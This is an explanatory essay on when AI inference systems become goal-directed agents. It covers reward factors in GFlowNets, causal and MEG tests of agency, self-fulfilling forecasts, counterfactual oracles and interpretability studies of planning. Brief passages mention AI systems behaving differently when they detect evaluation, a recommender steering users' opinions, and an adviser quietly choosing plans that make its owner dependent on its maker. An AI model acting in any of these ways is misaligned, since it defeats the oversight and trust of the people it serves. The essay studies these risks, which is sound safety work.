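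The equivalence also works in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues trained GFlowNets with a version of the deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On artificial grids, it converged faster than the usual GFlowNet methods when all used the same fixed backward policy. On a task of designing small molecules, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any of the other methods. The theorem doesn't cover networks that also learn their backward policy. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also cautions that results of this kind concern an objective with an entropy bonus, which differs from the objective of standard reinforcement learning.

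A reward-maximizing algorithm can train a GFlowNet, but that doesn't make the GFlowNet an agent. The diagnostic network's actions add faults to a list, and its reward is high for diagnoses that fit the data. The reward doesn't depend on whether the pump works tomorrow. Such training could satisfy consequence invariance, LawZero's condition that training never selects a predictor for the effects of its released answers. Bengio and colleagues accordingly rule out reinforcement learning whose reward creates a preference about future states of the world, but not every use of a reward.

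A posterior sampler can have a preference built in. In the molecule task, $R(x)$ comes from a prediction of how well a molecule binds to a particular protein, raised to a power between 4 and 16. At a power of 4, a molecule with twice the predicted score comes up 16 times as often. The designers chose this $R$ because they wanted molecules that bind well. Changing only $R$ would make the same training algorithm produce honest diagnoses.

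### Where a factor comes from

The most direct way to determine what a factor represents is to trace its source. The 1/4 is evidence if it came from a laboratory's test results, and a preference if it came from raters who liked good news. A useful check is whether different tastes would have changed the factor. Raters who preferred alarming answers would have produced a factor of 4, while the laboratory's result would have been the same whatever anyone hoped for.

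Human ratings often mix correctness with comfort. Raters may favor an answer for either reason or both, and a reward model trained on their choices learns a single score that combines them. Raters also disagree with one another; in two well-known studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, they agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If half of the factor's effect on the log-odds comes from real knowledge and half from comfort, the odds based on knowledge alone are 1:8, so the reported probability should be 11%.

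Consequence invariance can't replace this kind of tracing, because it holds for an exact posterior whatever the prior favors. To address this problem, Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the prior and the dataset are "purely epistemic inputs". Their guarantee doesn't cover the case where somebody engineers either one so that accurate answers lead toward harm.

Some factors in a model represent neither evidence nor desire. In generalized Bayesian inference, a statistician replaces the likelihood with $\exp(-\eta L)$, where $L$ measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data and $\eta$ sets how much the data count. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) defends this as a coherent way to update beliefs when the usual model is wrong. But *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (2021) points out that the new term need not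 be the probability of any observation. The loss can measure prediction error or an outcome someone wants to avoid, such as lost revenue, and it goes into the formula in the same place either way.

### Whether it follows the evidence

When nobody can trace a factor to its source, how it changes with new information may show what it is based on. If the laboratory admits that it never ran the test, a factor based on the test should disappear and the estimate should return to 20%, whereas a factor based on reassurance would stay and keep the estimate at 6%.

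Adding evidence is a much weaker test than withdrawing it, because a biased estimate can still update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose new data are ten times as likely if the product is harmful. The honest estimate moves from odds of 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%, and the reassuring one from 1:16 to 10:16, or 38%. Both odds rise tenfold, so an investigator who watched only the changes would not detect the bias. Mayraz shows the same for his optimists, whose beliefs respond properly to news but keep their original bias.

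The bias does show up over many cases, as a difference between the probabilities the network reports and how often the outcomes occur. If the network reports a 6% chance of harm in many similar cases and 20% of them cause harm, either something other than evidence influenced the reports or the evidence was misleading. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) argues similarly that a posterior built with loss-based factors is useful only once someone has established that its inferences are reliable.

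A sincere belief that things usually turn out well could cause the same gap at first, but experience would correct it. Suppose a network starts out considering harm rates of 1 in 17 (about 6%) and 1 in 5 equally likely. After 100 cases with 20 harms, the odds against the lower rate are almost 100,000 to 1. If the network still reports 6% for the next case given that record, it isn't revising its optimism in light of the evidence.

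The opposite experiment holds the evidence fixed and changes what is at stake. The economists Bénabou and Tirole say that motivated beliefs resist many forms of evidence but respond to costs, benefits and stakes. Mayraz cites a study by Knox and Inkster in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it, although they had learned nothing new about it. A network whose estimate of harm fell when someone mentioned the money already spent on the product would behave like those bettors. An estimate that stayed the same would prove less, because a network with a fixed habit of reassuring people would not respond to the money either.

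### Which variables it touches

What a factor can do also depends on which variables it applies to. Suppose the company can launch the product now, with a 20% chance of harm, or run more tests first, which reduces the chance to 5%. The model initially treats the two actions as equally likely. If a factor of 1/4 applies to future harm, then

$$p(\text{test first}) = \frac{0.95 + 0.05/4}{(0.95 + 0.05/4) + (0.8 + 0.2/4)} = \frac{0.9625}{1.8125} \approx 0.53$$

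The preference raises the probability of testing first from 50% to 53%. That is a small change, but a program that always took the more probable action would now test first every time. If the same factor applied instead to whether last year's product had caused harm, and nothing connected that to the present choice, the probability of testing first would stay at 50%. The factor would distort the network's estimate of the past without producing a plan.

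Evidence can also concern the future. Suppose a forecaster is four times as likely to predict "no harm" when no harm is coming than when harm is coming. That prediction would also raise the probability of testing first to 53%, but the 53% would be an inference about what the company will probably do. So a factor on future states deserves more suspicion of being a goal than a factor on settled facts does, but whether it is a goal or evidence still depends on where it came from.

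Factors on the network's own outputs are a special case. One example is the reward in KL-penalized training, which applies to the text the network produces. A reward for the words "the product is safe" could therefore leave the network's internal estimate of harm at 20% and change only what it prints. Bengio and colleagues connect this case to agency because training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them.

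### The objection that every model has a goal

If any positive factor can be a reward, then so can any prior. The pump starts out sound with probability 0.9, but we could instead describe the model as giving equal prior probability to a sound and a faulty pump, with a reward of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, for a sound one. We could do this for every probability in every model. Since a goal that can be read into any model explains nothing, a critic could fairly say that the ambiguity is a trick of notation.

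The critic is right about the pump. The 0.9 came from how often pumps break, and calling it a preference adds no new predictions. But including a goal in the model can be justified when it makes the description simpler. Suppose a network's answers to 20 unrelated safety questions are all more reassuring than the known evidence supports, by a factor of four. A single preference for reassuring answers would explain all 20, while explaining them by evidence would require 20 separate unreported findings, all of them good news. If such findings were as likely to be bad as good, the chance that all 20 were good would be about one in a million.

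The preference isn't always the simpler explanation, since one general belief that products are usually safe would be about as simple. We then have to decide between them by looking at where the factor came from and how it responds to a long record.

Interpreting a model as having goals can also lead to predictions that could prove wrong, which is a good reason to take the interpretation seriously. Mayraz fixes the payoffs independently of the beliefs and allows only one free parameter, $\psi$. In his example, a manager has a merger that is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that may or may not matter for a promotion. If it matters, success is worth 1 and failure −1; otherwise both are worth 0. With $\psi = \log 2$, the manager gives success a probability of 2/3. On learning that the merger matters for the promotion, the manager raises this to 4/5, although whether it matters is independent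 of whether it succeeds. An unbiased observer would stay at 1/2, and someone who was merely overconfident about mergers would stay at 2/3.

### A condition on the model

For inference to be free of goals, the model it runs on has to meet a condition of its own, in addition to any limits on the questions. Write the model as a product of factors $\phi_i$, each of which depends on some variables $x_i$. Let $E$ be all the evidence, including what people's wishes reveal about how they will behave, and let $U$ be what the designers, raters and users would like to be true or to hear. Then for every factor,

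$$\phi_i(x_i;\, E, U) = \phi_i(x_i;\, E, U') \quad \text{for all possible wishes } U \text{ and } U'$$

The condition is that, given the same evidence, different wishes would not have produced a different factor. The laboratory's 1/4 meets this condition, but the raters' 1/4 does not. The condition matters most for factors on future states and on the network's own outputs, where a preference can influence what happens. A model based on poor data can meet the condition and still be badly wrong.

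Designers can build in caution without breaking the condition if they keep their preference out of the posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The system it describes computes an ordinary posterior over theories of the world, then selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.8 and predicts a 5% chance of harm, while another has 0.2 and predicts 60%. The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so the system uses 60%, although the weighted average over both theories is 16%. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent data, and a prior that doesn't exclude the true theory, the selected theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The deliberate pessimism enters in a separate step that anyone can inspect, and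 the 0.8 and 0.2 still depend only on the prior and the evidence.

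## Whether the use of the outputs makes the system an agent

Even if a network's model reflects nobody's wishes, someone can still connect its outputs to a motor. On one view, this connection can make the network part of an agent without changing its weights, because agency depends on a system's causal role and not on the algorithm it runs.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit qualifies, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

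### A causal test

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns this over repeated trials starts going left.

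The test separates ordinary variables, such as the direction the mouse takes on one run, from mechanisms, which fix how a variable depends on its causes on every run. The slipperiness of the ice, the odds for the cheese, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction are all mechanisms. The experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the odds, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes.

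If the mouse's rule responds when the cheese is moved, the experimenter then stops the choice from affecting the outcome, for example by making the mouse land on a random side whatever it chooses. Once the mouse has learned this, the experimenter moves the cheese again. If the rule no longer responds, it had been responding because of what the choice would bring about, and the choice counts as an agent's decision.

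A similar intervention distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

### One network, three uses

In a variation of this example, a motorized toy replaces the mouse, and an inference network is added. The network reads a log of recent runs in which the toy went left or right at random. It conditions on the toy having reached the cheese, finds a 70% posterior probability for "right", and returns "right". If both directions were equally probable, it would return "left".

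Suppose first that a clerk files the answer and other people control the toy. When someone moves the cheese to the left, the log records the move and the answer changes to "left". But the answer has no effects to cut off, so it can't have changed for the sake of an effect, and the network isn't an agent by the causal test.

The test gives a different result if an engineer connects the answer to the motor. Cutting the answer off from its effects now means making the toy land on a random side whatever the motor does. In the log, the cheese then turns up equally often after "left" and "right", so the network returns "left" wherever the cheese is. The answer depended on where the cheese was only while the answer could affect where the toy went, so the system counts as an agent under the test, although the weights and the calculation are the same as before.

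The third possibility is that a person reads the answer and steers the toy. Here the cut means that the person ignores the answer. If the log records the toy's directions, it still shows which ones lead to the cheese, so the answer still follows the cheese and the network isn't an agent. If the log instead records the network's past advice, it shows that the advice makes no difference once the person stops listening. The answer then stops following the cheese, and the network is an agent. With a human reader, the verdict therefore depends on whether the network's data cover the effects of its own answers.

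Kenton and colleagues find this problem in a proposed content recommender. It scores recommendations by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, which is meant to remove any incentive to shift the user's opinions. But if engineers fit that model to records of how people reacted to recommended content, a change in how content sways people will also change the recommendations. The system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

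The result of the test also depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose a short program copies the network's answer to the motor, and we treat the answer and the motor's instruction as separate variables. Disconnecting the program doesn't change the log, so the answer still follows the cheese and the network fails the test. The program also fails, because it copies whatever it receives. We therefore find no agent, even though the toy keeps getting the cheese and adapts when the cheese moves. If we treat the answer and the instruction as one variable, we do find an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

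The network in this example adapts because it reads a fresh log each time. A network that had learned to say "right" in training and read no log would fail the test even when wired to the motor. Kenton and colleagues say most policies learned by reinforcement also fail it, but they count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, they say a thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently.

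### Two other accounts of the same network

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict its behavior. Two other accounts develop this idea mathematically, and they classify the three uses differently.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP whose state the decision-maker can't see directly. A machine counts as solving one if we can assign a belief $\psi(m)$ to every internal state $m$ in a consistent way. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new belief has to be the Bayesian posterior given that input. The output $\omega(m)$ also has to be the best action for the belief:

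$$\omega(m) = \pi^*\big(\psi(m)\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. They construct an example from a decision problem with a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden variable equals 1. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another action otherwise. It never receives a reward, because the rewards exist only in the interpretation.

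This definition does not refer to the machine's surroundings. The machine's beliefs may be wrong about the real world, and its "actions" may have no effect outside the interpretation. A network that meets the definition while wired to a motor therefore still meets it when disconnected. Few trained networks will meet it, though, because it requires exact Bayesian updating. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same research program, interprets only a system's observable behavior and ignores its internal state.

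Biehl and Virgo don't count a machine that only updates beliefs as an agent, since it has no goal and takes no actions. But little needs to be added for it to count as one. Suppose an exact version of the pump model prints its probability $a$ that the pump is faulty. Let $h$ be 1 if the pump is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and add a reward of $-(h-a)^2$. The output that maximizes expected reward is then the posterior probability, so the machine solves a decision problem in which the goal is accuracy.

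MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain utility than by supposing that it chooses at random. For each level of utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice among $N$ options, the score is

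$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \Big\langle \log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{N} \Big\rangle_{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $d$ is its choice in situation $s$, and $\pi'$ ranges over those most random policies. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. A mouse that goes toward it 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

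The score is provably zero for any utility that the choices can't affect. If the network always points to the cheese, its answers score 0 for finding cheese when the clerk files them and 0.69 when they control the motor. They also score 0.69 if a person follows them 60% of the time and otherwise goes the other way, because pointing to the cheese is still the only best policy and the score doesn't measure how much that policy achieves.

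| Use of the answer | Causal test | Consistent interpretation | MEG for finding cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | Not an agent | Solves a decision problem if its updating is exact and its answers are optimal | 0 |
| Read by a person who follows it 60% of the time | Not an agent, unless its log covers its own advice | Same as when filed | 0.69 |
| Wired to the motor | Agent | Same as when filed | 0.69 |

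The causal test and MEG also give different results for fixed rules. A simple circuit that always sends the toy toward the smell of cheese scores 0.69 on MEG. If someone swaps the motor's wires, the circuit sends the toy the wrong way every time and still scores 0.69, because MEG is as high for reliably avoiding a goal as for reliably reaching it. By the causal test, the circuit was never an agent, because its rule didn't change when the wiring did.

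MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behavior only under the conditions of measurement, but they object that the causal test relies on an arbitrary distinction between mechanisms and other variables. The same mouse can pass or fail depending on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms.

A score of zero for finding cheese doesn't rule out other goals either. The clerk has to read the answer to file it, and the network might have learned to influence the clerk. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can score misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable it is steering.

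For anyone worried about harm, the causal test and MEG are more useful because their results depend on whether the outputs control anything. But someone can later start using a network that had been stored away, and its classification would stay the same only under the interpretation account.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing an answer can change whether it is true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls predictions performative if they affect the outcomes they predict. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would have a smaller expected error, given the outcomes each would produce.

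Take the bank that is 5% likely to fail if a forecaster says 5% and 90% likely to fail if the forecaster says 90%. Suppose depositors withdraw their money whenever the published figure is 30% or more. If $q$ is the published forecast, the true probability of failure is

$$f(q) = \begin{cases} 5\% & \text{if } q < 30\% \\ 90\% & \text{if } q \ge 30\% \end{cases}$$

The forecast is self-fulfilling when $f(q) = q$, which happens only at 5% and 90%. Both are performatively stable, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy in this sense.

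If the forecaster publishes a figure, observes how often such banks fail and revises the figure to match, the first forecast determines where the figure ends up. Starting at 20% leads to 5%, and starting at 40% leads to 90%.

If engineers instead keep whichever forecaster made the smallest errors after publication, the choice depends on which outcome is easier to predict. A self-fulfilling forecast that the bank will fail with probability $q$ has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)$. This is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 90%, so the method favors the forecast that keeps the bank safe. But if a run made failure 99% likely, forecasting 99% would have an error of 0.0099, and the same method would favor the forecast that causes the run, even if nobody involved wanted the bank to fail.

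Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle gives an answer each time, but on a small random share $\epsilon$ of occasions, a device erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic process later compares the erased answer with what happened, and only those occasions earn a reward. With a score $S$ for answer $q$ and outcome $y$, the expected reward is

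$$\epsilon\, \big\langle S(q, y) \mid \text{erased} \big\rangle$$

Readers' reactions don't appear in this formula, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

The published forecast can still do harm. Suppose rumors are circulating, and the bank would be 40% likely to fail if no forecast were published. The oracle outputs 40%, the depositors withdraw their money, and failure becomes 90% likely. The forecast started a run even though the oracle had no incentive to start one.

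In the Scientist AI design, the question put to the Predictor includes the publication of the forecast. Bengio and colleagues treat the published forecast as a variable set by intervention, so the Predictor can estimate that publishing a forecast of 40% would make the probability of failure 90%, while publishing 5% would keep it at 5%. The scaffold then selects a forecast by its stated criteria, for example the safer of two self-fulfilling ones.

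Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling, and Bengio and colleagues then let the scaffold pick a forecast that comes as close as possible to being right. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank with a published risk of 30% or more, which lowers its risk to 5%, and ignores the others, which then fail 60% of the time. The closest forecast is 30%, which is 25 points too high, and the regulator rescues the bank. But if ignored banks failed only 50% of the time, a forecast of 29% would be only 21 points too low, and the same rule would leave the bank without a rescue. A rule that concerns only accuracy can therefore determine whether the bank is rescued.

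A scaffold that selects the safer forecast would publish a different one if depositors began to react differently, so it could count as an agent under the causal test.

### An adviser and an obedient actor

The part that acts can also be a person. Suppose an owner tells an advisory program what they want and carries out whatever plan it returns. The owner supplies the goal and the means to act, and the program does the planning. Together they can be an effective agent, though neither would be one alone.

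Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar arrangement from reinforcement learning, called actor-critic. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. For the toy mouse, the critic would list 0.70 for "right" and 0.30 for "left", and the actor would go right. If someone moved the cheese but kept the critic's list the same, the actor would still go right, so the actor alone doesn't adapt to where the cheese is. The critic's list would normally change when the cheese moved, but the critic's objective is only to predict the reward accurately.

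In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, the actor and the critic are two agents with different goals, and neither goal is to get the cheese. A diagram that showed only the critic as an agent would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. They say this would be a mistake, and that a simpler diagram treating the actor and critic as one decision-maker gives the right answer.

Under this analysis, the critic is also an agent whose goal is accuracy. By the same reasoning, almost any predictor would be an agent if we included the training that scores it. Calling a system an agent is therefore useful in this dispute only if we specify its goal, since a goal of accuracy on fixed data is far less worrying than a goal for the bank.

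If an actor always follows an adviser's advice, the adviser can bring about any action the actor can take. Suppose two plans each give the owner a 90% chance of success, but one also makes the owner dependent on the program's maker for spare parts. If the program always returns that plan, the owner gets what they asked for and may never learn about the other one. As with the two bank forecasts, the request determines only part of the outcome, and the rest depends on how the tie is broken.

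### A condition on the outputs

For inference to stay free of goals in use, the outputs have to meet a condition with two parts. The first concerns the answers. Let $a(x, u)$ be the network's answer to question $x$, including all the evidence supplied with it, when people will put the answer to use $u$. Then

$$a(x, \text{filed}) = a(x, \text{read}) = a(x, \text{executed}) \quad \text{for every question } x$$

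A question about the effects of publishing an answer has to specify which answer, as the Scientist AI's questions do. A network that meets this requirement doesn't adjust its answers based on whether they will have any effect. The requirement alone would still allow a constant bias toward reassuring answers, but the condition on the model already excludes that.

The second part is that no action may follow automatically from the network's answers. A person has to decide, and must be willing to act differently on learning that the action now leads somewhere else, even if the network's answer stays the same. Someone who sees the cheese move and ignores the advice to go right meets this requirement, but the copying program and the obedient owner do not.

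Researchers could test the first part by asking the network the same question twice, saying once that a clerk will file the answer and once that a program will carry it out. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, so matching answers in a test might not carry over to real use.

One objection to the second part is that it applies to a deployment rather than a network. A company could have people carefully review every answer for a year, and then an engineer could add a loop that executes the answers automatically. The network would be the same, but the deployment would no longer meet the condition. If the company had published the weights, it couldn't know how many such loops existed.

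The objection is correct, and it also applies to the Scientist AI's Predictor. But a certificate for the network alone would have to give the same verdict whether the answers are filed or drive the motor, even though the toy moves only in the second case. Biehl and Virgo's definition does give the same verdict in both cases, but it would also count an exact pump predictor as solving a decision problem. A certificate that covers agency in use therefore has to list the permitted uses, and it should lapse when someone adds another.

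## What studies of trained networks can tell apart

Researchers can examine a trained network's weights and activations, and several groups have found beliefs or plans there. Telling planning apart from goal-free inference is harder, because a good planner needs beliefs, and a network may also need plans just to predict planners well.

### Beliefs in a network that only predicts

Some of the clearest evidence of inference comes from small transformers whose task involved no planning. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained them to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. An ideal observer of such a process holds a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by filtering after every symbol, as in the pump example.

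One of the processes has three hidden states, so a belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded 64 activations at each position in the sequence and used linear regression to estimate the ideal observer's belief from them. The estimates reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The estimates did not reproduce it when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

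A second process, with 36 belief states, tested whether the network tracked more than the next symbol. Many of these states give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts further ahead. Distances between beliefs in the activations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but only loosely matched distances between next-symbol forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$).

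These processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. Their regression locates the posterior but does not identify how the network computed it. Failing to find a posterior this way would prove little, because a hand-built transformer they cite solves the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

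### Why a planner needs the same beliefs

The pump's operator now has two days left and only the noisy sensor, and must decide whether to run the pump on both days or service it first. If the pump is faulty with probability $b$, running it on both days earns $19.2 - 15.2b$ on average, while servicing it and then running it earns 10. Servicing is therefore better when $b$ is above about 61%. The operator should run the pump after one noisy reading, when $b$ is 31%, and service it after noisy readings on two days in a row, when $b$ is 71%.

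The operator can't choose well without something equivalent to $b$. This holds for every POMDP, because the posterior over states contains everything in the past observations that matters for the choice. A regression could therefore recover 31% and 71% from the activations of a network that runs the pump well, just as it could from those of a network that only forecasts faults. So decoding beliefs from a network gives good evidence that it performs inference, but almost no evidence that it doesn't plan.

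A player who sees the whole board does not need to infer the current state of the game, so researchers who study such games have looked for representations of the future instead.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called a DRC that plays Sokoban, running a few rounds of computation before each move. It learns by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of the game.

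The most detailed account of how the network plans is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of activations that lines up with the board. The paper finds that 59 of them store paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the player will later push a box on that square to the right.

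The weights between these channels build the plan by extending paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step. This reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the box and agent channels changed the next move as intended 88.1% of the time.

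Their work builds on *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from activations. The probes predicted which way the player would enter each square and which way it would push a box off that square.

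They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Adding the probes' directions to the last layer's activations made the network choose the long route in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which a decoded plan encounters a problem and changes, though the plans also became more accurate when the network had extra rounds of computation.

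Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They point to a difference between its apparent values and its training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the path activations don't encode a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects to the box sooner, and the researchers used this difference in timing to make it take the longer one.

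This is a strong case for planning, but part of its strength comes from facts outside the activations. The researchers knew that training had rewarded solved puzzles and that the outputs moved the player. A different network could be shown the start and end of a finished puzzle and trained to work out how the boxes reached their targets. It could also sensibly extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Planning is especially hard to distinguish from this kind of reconstruction in Sokoban, because planning inference has no distinctive form when the results of moves are certain and nothing is hidden.

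Behavior gives another clue. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this. Pacing doesn't move the boxes, so it can help only through its effect on the network's later moves. Training on fixed records of play would not encourage pacing unless the recorded players also paced.

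### A chess network trained to predict a planner

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a tree search, which explores them. The most studied version of the network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It learned to match the share of a search that went to each move, so it was trained to predict what a planner will do. This makes it hard to separate prediction from planning in this network.

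In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested the network with search switched off, on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on a slightly altered board into a run on the original board and measures how much the output changes. In a middle layer, patching the activation for the square where the player's second move would land, two turns ahead, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

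Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from that later square back to the landing square of the first move. A probe identified the later square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

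More recent work shows that the look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would make if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Patching the same squares still had an effect, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

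Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favor safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. The researchers don't yet know how the network implements this preference for safe moves, and they tested its causes in only one network.

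In 97% of the failures, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. If planning means choosing actions by their predicted consequences, the network made the right predictions in these positions but did not choose by them. The result of an inference algorithm could also fail to determine the network's move.

Whether Leela's network plans or predicts also depends on how people use it. Inside the full engine, its output is a forecast of where the search will go, but the same output is a choice when researchers run the network without a search and play its top move. Jenner and colleagues' patching results would be identical in both cases.

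### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models raise the same difficulty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute that approximates the model's internal computation using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then checked their findings by changing the features' activity in the real model.

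In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. They also affected earlier words in the line, such as "like" in a comparison that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers injected a different word at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in that word in 70% of cases across 25 poems. In the "rabbit" couplet, the same kind of change at any other position had no effect.

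It is natural to describe this as planning, as Lindsey and colleagues do, but it can also be described as inference about a poet's plan. A human poet often has the rhyme in mind before writing the line, so a model trained to predict text has reason to infer that word early and use it to predict the words leading up to it. Changing the inferred word would then change the whole line, as the injections did. The first description treats the rhyme as the model's plan and the second treats it as the poet's, but when the model writes the poem itself, there is no other poet whose plan it could be.

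A model can also encode a coming rhyme without using it. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, looked for future rhymes in three families of language models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

### Decoding, matching and intervening

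These studies rely on three kinds of evidence, and each can fail in its own way.

| Method | Example | What success establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a quantity | Beliefs in Shai and colleagues' transformers | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Matching a procedure | Path-building weights in Sokoban | How the network computes the quantity | Whether the procedure reconstructs or plans |
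| Changing an internal variable | An injected rhyme word | The output depends on the variable | Whether the output is a forecast or a choice |

Decoding gives the weakest evidence, and results like Ma and Rui's are only one reason. In Sokoban, probes for the player's route put weight on channels that merely correlated with it. Editing activations along the probes' directions changed the player's move as intended 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels they identified directly.

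Matching an algorithm is a stricter test of a network. The transformers in Garnier-Brun et al., for example, reproduced even the errors of belief propagation. But planners and predictors can use the same procedure, so a match alone doesn't show which one a network is.

A successful intervention on an internal variable shows that the network's output depends on it, which rules out information that the network ignores. Success alone doesn't show whether the network only forecasts or also chooses actions, because the intervention would work in either case. Suppose a researcher overwrote a network's 31% probability of a pump fault with 71%. A network that only forecasts would print a higher risk, and a network that runs the pump would service it.

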